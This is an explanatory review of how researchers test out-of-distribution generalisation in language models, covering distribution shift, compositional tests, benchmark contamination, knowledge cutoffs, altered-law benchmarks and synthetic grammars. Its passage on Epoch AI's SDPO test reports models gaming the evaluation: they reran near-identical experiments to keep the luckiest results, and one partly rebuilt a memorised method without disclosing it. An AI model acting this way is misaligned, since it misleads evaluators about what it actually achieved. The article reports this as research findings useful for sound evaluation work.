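# Testing out-of-distribution generalisation in language models with synthetic, filtered and historical training data

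## What counts as out of distribution for a language model?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. It learns to do this from a large body of existing writing, called its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is how well the model performs on cases that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. Researchers care about such cases because a right answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of generalisation, since the training data may have contained the answer or something close to it.

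A photograph of a lorry is clearly out of distribution for a classifier that sorts photographs of birds by species, because no species is the right answer. The distinction is harder to draw for a language model. Almost every word in a test question also occurs somewhere in the training data, but almost no long sentence does, so whether the question counts as out of distribution depends on whether we compare words or whole sentences.

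### How a language model learns from text

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers measure training data in tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers start with a network whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, also called weights) are random, run a very large body of text through it, and adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting each next token. They can use so much text because nobody has to label it by hand. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two stages of 100 billion tokens or fewer. Its developers also released all of the data, which few developers do.

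Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It typically takes minutes to hours, while pretraining a large commercial model may take months, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

In-context learning changes no parameters. For example, a user types three English words, each with its French translation, then a fourth English word, and the model supplies the French. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, anything learned this way is lost by the next call unless the user supplies it again. Because of in-context learning, a question in an OOD test can be far from the pretraining data and still come with everything needed to answer it.

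### Density shift and support shift

The training distribution gives the probability that the process behind the training data produces each possible text. Its support is the set of texts with probability above zero. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) uses these definitions to distinguish two kinds of test. Under a density shift, the test draws on the same support as the training data but in different proportions, while under a support shift, the test cases lie outside the training support.

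*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) includes simulations that train a model on random functions whose coefficients lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A test with coefficients between 0.5 and 1 is a density shift, because training covered that range, if thinly. A test with coefficients between 1 and 2 is a support shift, because training never included those values. A test with coefficients between 0 and 2 mixes the two, and an average score would not show which half of the range the errors came from.

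Terminology varies by field. *Contextures* (2025), for instance, uses "subpopulation shift" when the support of the test data lies within that of the training data, and "domain generalization" when the test data may fall outside it.

### Ten colours and ten objects

Suppose a program writes short sentences such as "the red cup is on the shelf". It has ten colours and ten objects, which make 100 pairs, but it only writes 90 of them. Each colour lacks one object and each object lacks one colour. For example, the program never writes "red key", though it writes about red cups and blue keys. The 90 pairs come up equally often, so each accounts for 1/90 of the sentences, about 1.1%, and every colour and every object appears in a tenth of them.

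Suppose a model is trained on this text and then tested on sentences of which half, rather than 10%, are about red things. Each red pair rises from 1.1% of the sentences to 5.6%, and every other pair falls to 0.6%. This is a density shift. Every pair in the test also appears in the training text, and a model that had learned all 90 pairs equally well would score as before. If the score drops, the model had learned red things less well than the rest.

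A second test uses only the ten missing pairs. Each has a probability of zero in training and one tenth in the test, so this is a support shift. However, the model has seen both words of every missing pair many times in other pairs. It will do well if what it learned from seeing "red" before nine other objects carries over to "key".

A third test uses questions about teal things, although the training text never mentions teal. This is also a support shift, but a much more severe one. Being able to combine known parts does not help, because nothing in the training text shows that "teal" is a colour. If the prompt supplied that information, the test would measure in-context learning.

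*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports a real experiment similar to the teal test. Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict the formation energy of materials, each time leaving out every material that contained a chosen element. A network that represents atoms by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, where 1 is a perfect fit. A language model that used written descriptions of the crystals did worst in most of these tests, although it had done well on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model treats an element's symbol as one more token, with no built-in similarity to its neighbours in the periodic table. If so, the network could relate the missing element to elements in its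 training data, but the language model had no more to go on than it would with teal.

Some cases are intermediate. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examines a network by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni that works with small invented languages. One colour word appears only once in the examples, on its own, and the test uses it in longer phrases. The network made several kinds of error, although an earlier report had described it as perfectly systematic.

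### New pairs, familiar parts

Is "red key" new? Counting pairs, yes. Counting parts, no: "red" and "key" are each as common in the test as in the training text. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned this ambiguity into a pair of measurements. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds, and compute for each how far the test departs from the training data:

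divergence = 1 − Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

Here p is an item's share of the training data, q is its share of the test data, and the sum runs over all items. The result is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no item in common. α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes the result depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training and much less on how often. With colours and objects as the atoms and pairs as the compounds, the three tests give the following results.

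| Test | Divergence of parts | Divergence of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the sentences about red things | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| The ten missing pairs | 0 | 1 |
| Teal, with each of the ten objects | 0.5 | 1 |

A test on the missing pairs has the minimum atom divergence and the maximum compound divergence. Keysers and colleagues recommend this kind of test, with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence as high as the data allow, because any failure then comes from combining words rather than from unfamiliar words. In their experiments with questions about films, people and companies, accuracy fell steeply as compound divergence rose.

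That pattern may not be general. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) found that models did better on new combinations when the training sentences had a greater variety of grammatical constructions, which they note conflicts with the idea that compound divergence explains the difficulty. Their tests also show that a "part" need not be a word. In one test, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as the object of a sentence in training and then as the subject in testing, so the model has seen the words and the phrase before but not in that position.

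In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) describe an experiment similar to the colour example. They invented a language in which any of 50 words of one category can precede any of 50 words of another. They held out about a tenth of the 2,500 pairs for testing, but every word still appeared in the training text. In a second language, with ten words per category and longer sentences, they tracked the probability that models of three sizes gave to training sentences and to grammatical sentences missing from the training set. At first the two probabilities rose together, so the models handled the missing combinations almost as if they were familiar. With much longer training, the two larger models gave the training sentences even higher probability and the missing ones lower probability. The training data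 had not changed, so a model's success on a missing combination depends on how long it trained as well as on what it trained on.

The difficulty of the test also depends on how many pairs are missing from training. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with artificial images of objects, where training included between a tenth and nine tenths of the possible objects. At the low end, the models recognised the remaining objects about as well as a model that ignores which features belong together would. They became almost perfect as coverage grew, but needed a larger share when the number of possible objects was small. Training on 90 of 100 pairs is therefore a fairly easy version of the test.

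Counting pairs can also overstate how new a test is. Suppose "mug" and "cup" are both among the ten objects and mean the same thing. If the training text contains "red cup" but not "red mug", then "red mug" is new in form but not in meaning. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied the same problem in chains of simple string operations, where two different chains can compute the same result. Models trained only on final outputs appeared to handle new chains, but their accuracy dropped to near zero when no test chain computed the same thing as a training chain. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that "unseen" should mean new in function. That seems right for chains of operations, but it is much harder to tell when two ordinary sentences do the same thing.

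There is no standard usage that settles what counts as out of distribution. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) says that "combinatorial generalization" has no agreed definition. It gives the example of training on blue circles and red squares and testing on blue squares.

### Why the training set and the distance both matter

All the figures in the table depend on knowing what the program wrote. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company knows what the training data contains, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that this makes it hard to state which test distributions the training mixture covers. Test questions or their answers can then be in the training data without anyone noticing, a problem called contamination.

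Two studies of adjectives show the difference between presuming that a test item is new to a model and checking that it is. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024) tests models on adjective-noun pairs with a recorded frequency of zero, and finds that nearly all the models handle these about as well as common pairs. However, the models had only "presumably" never seen the zero-frequency pairs. *Black Big Boxes* (2024) uses a model with an open training corpus and copies saved throughout training. Counting adjective pairs in each training batch shows when each pair first appears, so a pair tested just before then is certain to be new to the model. The model still did fairly well at ordering such adjectives.

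When the training data are closed, researchers sometimes fall back on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used perplexity to measure how far typos, translation and odd word order had moved a statement from the training data. They checked the method on a model with an open corpus and found that perplexity tracked how often the word sequences in a statement occurred there. Perplexity is a reasonable stand-in, but a model that generalises well will give "red key" a low perplexity even if that pair was missing from its training data, so the pair will wrongly appear familiar.

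Even when the training set is known, whether a test case is out of distribution (OOD) depends on how its distance from the training data is measured. One geometric definition counts a test case as familiar only if it lies within the convex hull of the training data, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every training point. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that a new point almost never lies within the hull when there are more than about 100 dimensions, so practically every test is OOD by this definition. Informal labels can also call a test OOD when its cases are close to the training data. Li and colleagues ran more than 700 materials tests, each holding out some element or crystal symmetry, and found that most used cases in regions that the training data covered well.

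Whether a test is out of distribution also depends on the unit of text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typos to the test, creating unfamiliar words from familiar letters. When Voigt and colleagues tested models that write small programs, accuracy fell by 30% on programs outside the training support in structure, but did not fall on programs outside it in behaviour. A claim that a model "fails out of distribution" is therefore incomplete without specifying the kind of distance from the training data.

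### Three ways to control the data

Researchers who want to know what a model has not read can control its training data in three ways.

- They can generate the text from known rules, as in the colour example, which gives up most of the richness of real language: the programs of Voigt and colleagues have one variable and at most six operations.
- They can remove a subject from natural text, which gives up certainty about what is left, because hints and stray mentions may survive the filter.
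- They can stop the text at a past date, which gives up the choice of what to withhold, since everything written later goes at once, and for an early date that is most of the text a modern model would train on.

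## Why is it hard to show that a test is new to a web-trained model?

Most widely used language models learned from text that their developers collected from the web. To claim that a test is new to such a model, a researcher has to show that neither the questions nor the answers were in that text. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models.

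### Searching the training data

For most commercial models, only the developer can search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders have to rely on signs in the model's behaviour, such as completing a test question word for word, and further training can hide those signs. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with a model fine-tuned on test questions, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. One detection method averaged 57% after 64 steps of this training and 53% after 156, where 50% is no better than guessing. A method that uses a reference for comparison scored 88% after 64 steps.

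Test questions can enter training data through web pages that quote them, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, or public datasets that include them. Developers who search their own data for these questions mostly match strings of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, sets out one such procedure. Software looks for any run of eight tokens that a training document shares with a benchmark question, extends the match token by token and scores the overlap. The developers then delete documents that score 0.85 or higher. They found little contamination, but they note that the search will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

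*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines the second of these gaps by fine-tuning four models on Arabic translations of test items and then testing them on the English originals. Checks designed for English gave only limited evidence of what the models had been trained on. Because the test items were added deliberately during fine-tuning, the experiment does not show how often translated items appear in pretraining data.

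A test that is new when it comes out may not stay new. People post the questions, discuss them and publish solutions, and the next web crawl collects all of this. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test questions private because contamination is irreversible and the risk of it grows as a benchmark ages.

### Duplicates in meaning

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much contamination string matching misses in the openly released training data of the Olmo 3 models. They use "soft contamination" for training items that are equivalent to a test item but worded differently. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

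To search for duplicates, they first converted text into embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test item, they took up to 100 training items from the closest 0.1% of each of five datasets. A second model then judged whether each training item duplicated the test item.

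Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Checking only each problem's closest match would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran these duplicates through filters that several developers had described. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

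The CodeForces figure could be too high. When the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand, they found that the judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At that rate, 100 non-duplicates would produce about five false hits, enough to give almost any problem a "duplicate". A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the figure depends on how well that second check worked. The figure could also be too low, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the search covered only a hundredth of the pretraining data. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates.

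"Contamination" may also be the wrong word for MBPP. One of its problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that programmers had solved many times before the benchmark existed. A solution could therefore be in the training data without anyone having leaked the test.

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR contains reasoning problems set in short stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. Where there were several kinds of rewording, the table gives the range of results.

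| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Exact copies: copied half | Exact copies: other half | Reworded: copied half | Reworded: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on problems without duplicates in the training data as on those with them. Deleting only the contaminated questions from a benchmark may therefore leave inflated scores on the rest. Training on items that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates made little difference, so a shared topic does not explain the gain. However, the training items included worked solutions by a stronger model, and the gains were larger when a better model wrote them.

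The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Rewording had little effect or made things worse, and Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, an error its developers have since fixed.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe the overall pattern as "shallow generalization", meaning gains that extend to the rest of a benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. On the benchmark they used for comparison with MuSR, Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the roughly 24% expected from guessing, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. After training on reworded MBPP problems, the model also improved on another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like ordinary learning.

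They then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of items are duplicates, then about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any given test problem. Adding reworded MuSR problems at this rate raised three models' scores on the other half of the benchmark by 10 to 11 percentage points compared with clean training. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the cleanly trained model got worse. The amount of duplication was also higher than it sounds. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. And because 125 problems had duplicates at once, reworded MuSR problems made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

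### Does a model's knowledge stop when its developer says it does?

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which no text is meant to be in the training data. The actual cutoff can be earlier or later than the stated date. If it is later, a test written after the stated date may not be new to the model.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated models' cutoffs by giving them successive versions of the same documents and noting when perplexity began to rise. For many subjects, this "effective" cutoff was well before the stated one. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains that a recent collection of web pages still includes old ones, and that software that removes near-duplicates may keep an outdated version. Cheng and colleagues could check which versions had gone into Ai2's Olmo because its training data is open, but they could not confirm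 their estimates for closed models in the same way.

For a test of novelty, the worse error is a stated cutoff that is earlier than the model's latest training data, because the model may already have seen the test material. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Some cutoffs cover only pretraining, while data from later stages may be more recent. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, for the date of that year's meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. It reported no meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because the press had discussed a possible November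 visit in October. A model's release date is a firmer limit on what it has seen, at least if it has no web access and its weights and built-in instructions have not changed since.

The example also shows that questioning a model is a poor way to find out what it has learned. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. Many models had learned about the reform and used that information when the question mentioned it, but answered from the old map when it didn't. A researcher who asked only questions that didn't mention the reform would have wrongly concluded that it came after these models' cutoffs.

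### Forecasts of the past

Economists face the same problem when they test how well a language model forecasts. Testing it on 2015 is much quicker than waiting for next year's figures, but a model trained on text about 2015 may just repeat what happened instead of forecasting it.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, state this problem formally. Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on everything available, and θₜ the parameters that the same training would have produced from information up to date t. A researcher who asks for a forecast as of date t wants the answer that θₜ would give, but has only θ. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that answers from θ cannot rule out any possible answer from θₜ, however many are collected and however the model is instructed to ignore later events. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be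 a real forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time.

This result covers only what follows without further assumptions. Someone who knew how a particular model responds to such instructions could conclude more, but it is hard to see how they would learn that without θₜ to compare against. Vintage language models, trained only on text from before a chosen date, are an attempt to build θₜ directly.

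Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date seems to do very little. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and say whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, but 40% for quarters after its real training cutoff. The data end in early 2025, so the 40% figure rests on about five quarters, but the other two are far too high to come from forecasting.

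Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) observe in *Total Recall?* that a good forecast is not strong evidence of leakage, because a capable forecaster would also be right, so they looked at mistakes instead. Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled American unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but was much less precise about economic growth. When they asked for the growth figure as first published, its answers blended that figure with later revisions, which no forecaster at the time could have known. Mistakes of this kind can show that later information affected a model's answers, but their absence would not prove that the model had worked out its answers rather than recalled them.

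### Disguising the question

Researchers can try to stop a model from recognising a test question by removing identifying details. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by removing names, numbers, places and dates from transcripts of companies' calls with investors about their results. GPT-4o still identified one transcript as coming from Ethan Allen, a furniture company, in the first quarter of 2018, though little was left beyond remarks about production delays, a large order and design centres. It also named the right company for every masked Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. Even if a model can't name the company, the masking may not have worked, because the model can still draw on what it knows about the industry or period.

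*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to research. The project was first presented as a set of landmark discoveries rewritten as puzzles, without the vocabulary of their fields. The full study uses 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One model turns a paper's abstract into a statement of the problem that leaves out the solution. A second model, given only this statement, proposes a solution and revises it in response to criticism. A judge model then assesses whether the proposal would work and whether it matches the published solution.

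The best system succeeded on 70 to 74% of problems, depending on which model supplied the outside criticism, but matched the published approach on only 17 to 19%. A proposal that differs from one paper may still come from another, so these results do not show that the system solved problems rather than recalling solutions, although Mishra and colleagues take them as evidence that it did. One problem was to make a certain kind of neural network give accurate confidence estimates. The published solution borrowed from models of spiking neurons, but both language models proposed well-known statistical methods, which would have appeared many times in their training data.

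The matches are also hard to interpret. In one case, two models arrived at the published idea of extending a type of associative memory to curved space. This would be impressive if neither had seen the paper, but Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that some papers may have been online before the models' cutoffs. They therefore used submissions to the 2026 conference when they asked twenty researchers to compare the models' solutions with the published ones. The researchers preferred the models' solutions in 73.5% of the comparisons where they judged that one solved the problem better. Their agreement was only fair, and nobody had put the models' proposals into practice.

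Disguising a test question makes it harder for a familiar phrase to trigger a familiar answer, but it cannot show that the answer was absent from the training data, because it changes only the question.

### Changing the answer

A more thorough remedy is to change the facts so that the remembered answer is wrong. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) does this with the laws of physics. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, a model that recited Newton's law would fail, but one that ran experiments and fitted an equation to the results could succeed.

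The benchmark has 324 tasks, 27 in each of 12 areas of physics. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains that the altered laws keep their units consistent and that the model chooses which experiments to run before it proposes an equation. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) breaks down each area's tasks into three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three settings. In the simplest setting, the model measures the law directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system whose other equations are given. An answer counts as correct if it is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, ignoring the values of constants. GPT-5 had the best result in *NewtonBench*, with 75.9% of the laws correct overall but only 40.3% in the most complex systems.

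Success here is good evidence that the model did not simply recite the textbook law, but weaker evidence that it could have discovered the original. Newton had to work out that mass and distance were the quantities that mattered, whereas *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that in NewtonBench the relevant variables are known from the start. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) likewise argues that interactive physics tests mostly adjust familiar laws and so leave the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. A model that has learned the inverse-square law also has a very good starting point for finding an inverse-cube one.

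Prior knowledge can also lower a model's score. A model may give the familiar law even when the measurements contradict it, in which case a low score reflects its training data and not a general inability to find laws from data. Two other benchmarks make the effect of prior knowledge easier to examine. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much prior knowledge the model receives about a problem. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) pairs problems based on published laws and real data with simulated worlds whose hidden equations are variations on those laws. If a model does much better on the real laws than on the variants, recall is a likely reason, although the two kinds of task may also differ in difficulty.

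### Asking about what came later

The remaining option is to use a real question whose answer appeared after the model's training ended. The tester doesn't have to disguise or invent anything, and the model cannot have read the answer if it appeared safely after the training cutoff or if the question dates from after the model's release.

A model that hasn't seen the answer to a test question may still be able to deduce it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who learns in 2025 that the question has been settled can infer that she did not, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and 10% in another, could be answered this way. Web search also leaks answers, because search engines often get the dates of pages wrong.

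Recent questions are also scarce. If a model scores 70% on 20 questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that such small samples cannot reliably separate skill from memory, and they object to the common practice of using them as a quick check on results from earlier periods.

Testers can avoid the wait by using unpublished problems. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) collects problems in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as its developers knew, were not public, but some of the physicists who solved them had used AI tools to do so, so the developers could not rule out a leak. The problems also require extending an existing result with known techniques, so the method may be familiar even if the answer is new. Open problems have no existing solution to leak, and AI agents have now solved several in mathematics.

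*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a particularly demanding test of this kind, which the research group Epoch AI ran in 2026. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models trained before the SDPO paper came out, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, program it, run experiments and improve on the results.

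Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point, or 35% on a more generous count that ignores how much its method slowed training. Its progress seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, which the evaluators excluded.

The low scores of the first two models do not show how close they came to the idea, because at least some of the difficulty lay in carrying out the research. Epoch AI also tested models that already had the idea, and none matched the original result. Fable 5 was given the SDPO paper, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the work was under way, both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and even searched the code it had been given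 for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

By the time Epoch AI wrote up the results, SDPO was no longer new to the latest models, so a fair repeat of the test would need a different paper.

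## What do models trained on rule-generated data show?

If a program writes all of a model's training text, researchers know exactly what the model has read, and they can work out which test cases are missing from it. Experiments of this kind mostly follow the same steps:

1. Write rules that generate examples. The rules can be a grammar, a small programming language or a simulator, such as one that computes the orbits of planets.
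2. List or sample the examples that the rules allow, and decide how to measure the distance between them.
3. Hold some of them out for testing, such as certain combinations, certain lengths or everything beyond a certain distance.
4. Train a model on the rest from scratch, so that it brings no knowledge from the web.
5. Compare the model's accuracy on test cases at different distances from the training data.

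The rules also determine the right answer to every question, so a program can mark thousands of answers. Researchers have much less control over text written by another language model, because that model has usually learned from the web.

### Strings of digits with a hidden grammar

Researchers had already tested neural networks on small invented languages, but much of the current work follows *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), the first in a series of papers. Allen-Zhu and Li generated their training text from context-free grammars, which are lists of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. In one grammar, the starting symbol can become, for example, "20 21" or "20 19 21". Further rules replace each of those symbols, and after six rounds the result is a string of up to 729 digits, each of them 1, 2 or 3.

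The model sees only the digits. A short stretch of digits could have come from several different symbols, so the model has to consider many ways of dividing up a string to tell whether the string obeys the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately made the grammars harder than one derived from real English sentences, which a model with about 100,000 parameters could learn.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and had them complete new strings from the first 50 digits. The better designs obeyed the grammar most of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, since the hardest grammar probably allows more than 10⁸⁰ strings. Chance cannot explain it either, because a random string would almost certainly break the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li could also recover the hidden symbols from the models' internal states almost perfectly, although those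 symbols never appear in the training text.

However, the new strings came from the same process as the training strings, so they were unseen but still in distribution. A harder test changed some of the opening digits at random, for example 15% of them, and required the model to continue correctly. Models trained on clean strings did this badly, but adding errors to the training data at a rate of 10% greatly improved their performance.

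Later parts of the series apply the method to other skills, including grade-school mathematics (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024), storing facts and learning from mistakes. Part 4.1 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compares model designs on five generated tasks. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links between items and must name the item that comes, say, eight links after a given one, without writing down the steps between. Another measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter.

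### Measuring the distance between programs

Voigt and colleagues, whose definitions of density shift and support shift appear earlier, built their experiment around measuring how far each test example was from the training data, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not measure. Their models are given 1,000 input-output pairs and have to write a formula that produces them. The formulas combine a variable x with the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. Voigt and colleagues listed every formula with up to six operations, then removed duplicates and formulas that gave too few valid outputs, which left about 7 million.

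They then placed each formula on two maps. For the structural map, they cut the formula's tree of operations into small overlapping pieces and counted the pieces. For the behavioural map, they computed the formula's outputs over a range of inputs and rescaled them so that only the shape of the curve mattered. They compressed each result into 32 numbers, which give the formula's position on that map. The distance between two formulas is the straight-line distance between their points on a map. For example, "x" and "x + x" have different structures, but their behavioural distance is zero because both give the same rising straight line after rescaling.

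To test the density shift, Voigt and colleagues drew three training sets of a million formulas each. One was spread evenly over the structural map and one over the behavioural map. The third, which they call "diverse", was spread evenly over the distinct functions and included different ways of writing each function. They tested every model on unseen formulas drawn in each of the three ways. The table gives pass@1, where pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

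| Training set | Diverse test | Behavioural test | Structural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Even over behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

Voigt and colleagues summarise this as a rise from about 10% to about 19% from more diverse sampling. That compares the diverse model with the weakest alternative, and the diverse test matched only the diverse model's training distribution. The structural test is a fairer comparison because it was out of distribution for both the behavioural and the diverse model. On that test, the diverse model scored nearly twice as high as the behavioural model, and slightly higher than the model trained on the structural set itself. On the behavioural test, however, the diverse model scored 18.9%, while the model trained on that distribution scored 30.5%.

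To test the support shift, they drew a boundary around the centre of each map that enclosed 80% of the formulas, trained on formulas inside it and tested on both sides. Pass@1 was 13.1% on both sides of the behavioural boundary, but fell from 18.8% inside the structural boundary to 13.0% outside it, the 30% drop mentioned earlier. The structural gap remained with ten attempts per problem, at 41.6% inside and 30.5% outside.

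The density results are some evidence against the idea that formulas far from the centre are harder to write whether or not they are new. The structural test gives extra weight to sparsely populated parts of the map, yet the diverse model did as well on it as on its own test. Unusual structures therefore don't seem much harder for a model whose training covered them.

In the density tests, the out-of-distribution formulas that a model solved tended to be closer to its training data than the ones it failed on. Voigt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models interpolate between known examples rather than compose solutions from first principles. Larger models were more accurate, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power. The largest model had only eight layers and trained on one graphics card in about a day, so it is unclear whether this trend continues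 at much larger scales.

### Rotating and shifting letters

Voigt and colleagues' models wrote their formulas directly, but many current models write out intermediate steps first, a practice called chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these steps help with unfamiliar problems. Their system, DataAlchemy, uses short strings of letters and two main operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical problem gives four letters and two operations, and the model writes the result of the first operation before the final answer.

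Two operations give four possible ordered pairs: rotate-rotate, rotate-shift, shift-rotate and shift-shift. Models got every problem right when tested on pairs they had seen in training. When they were trained on the first three pairs and tested on shift-shift, they got 0.01% right. They performed the first shift correctly every time but almost always got the second wrong.

In one error, a model trained only on rotate-shift was asked to rotate HUSP twice. It correctly rotated the letters once to get UHFC, but then shifted them to get HFCU, as it had always done in training. The right answer was HUSP, since two rotations of 13 places cancel out.

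Models could also get the answer right and the steps wrong. Those trained on rotate-shift and tested on shift-rotate did so every time. They applied the operations in the order used in training, which happens to give the same result. When Zhao and colleagues added a third operation for which order matters, reversing the order reduced the accuracy of both steps and answers to 0%.

Changes of length had a similar effect. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ, one model answered with four letters instead of five. Models trained only on two-step problems failed on problems with one or three steps, sometimes padding a one-step problem to make it longer. To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Accuracy fell as the changes became more frequent, and insertions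 reduced it most.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They also prove a limit on the error a model can make on test data:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling error

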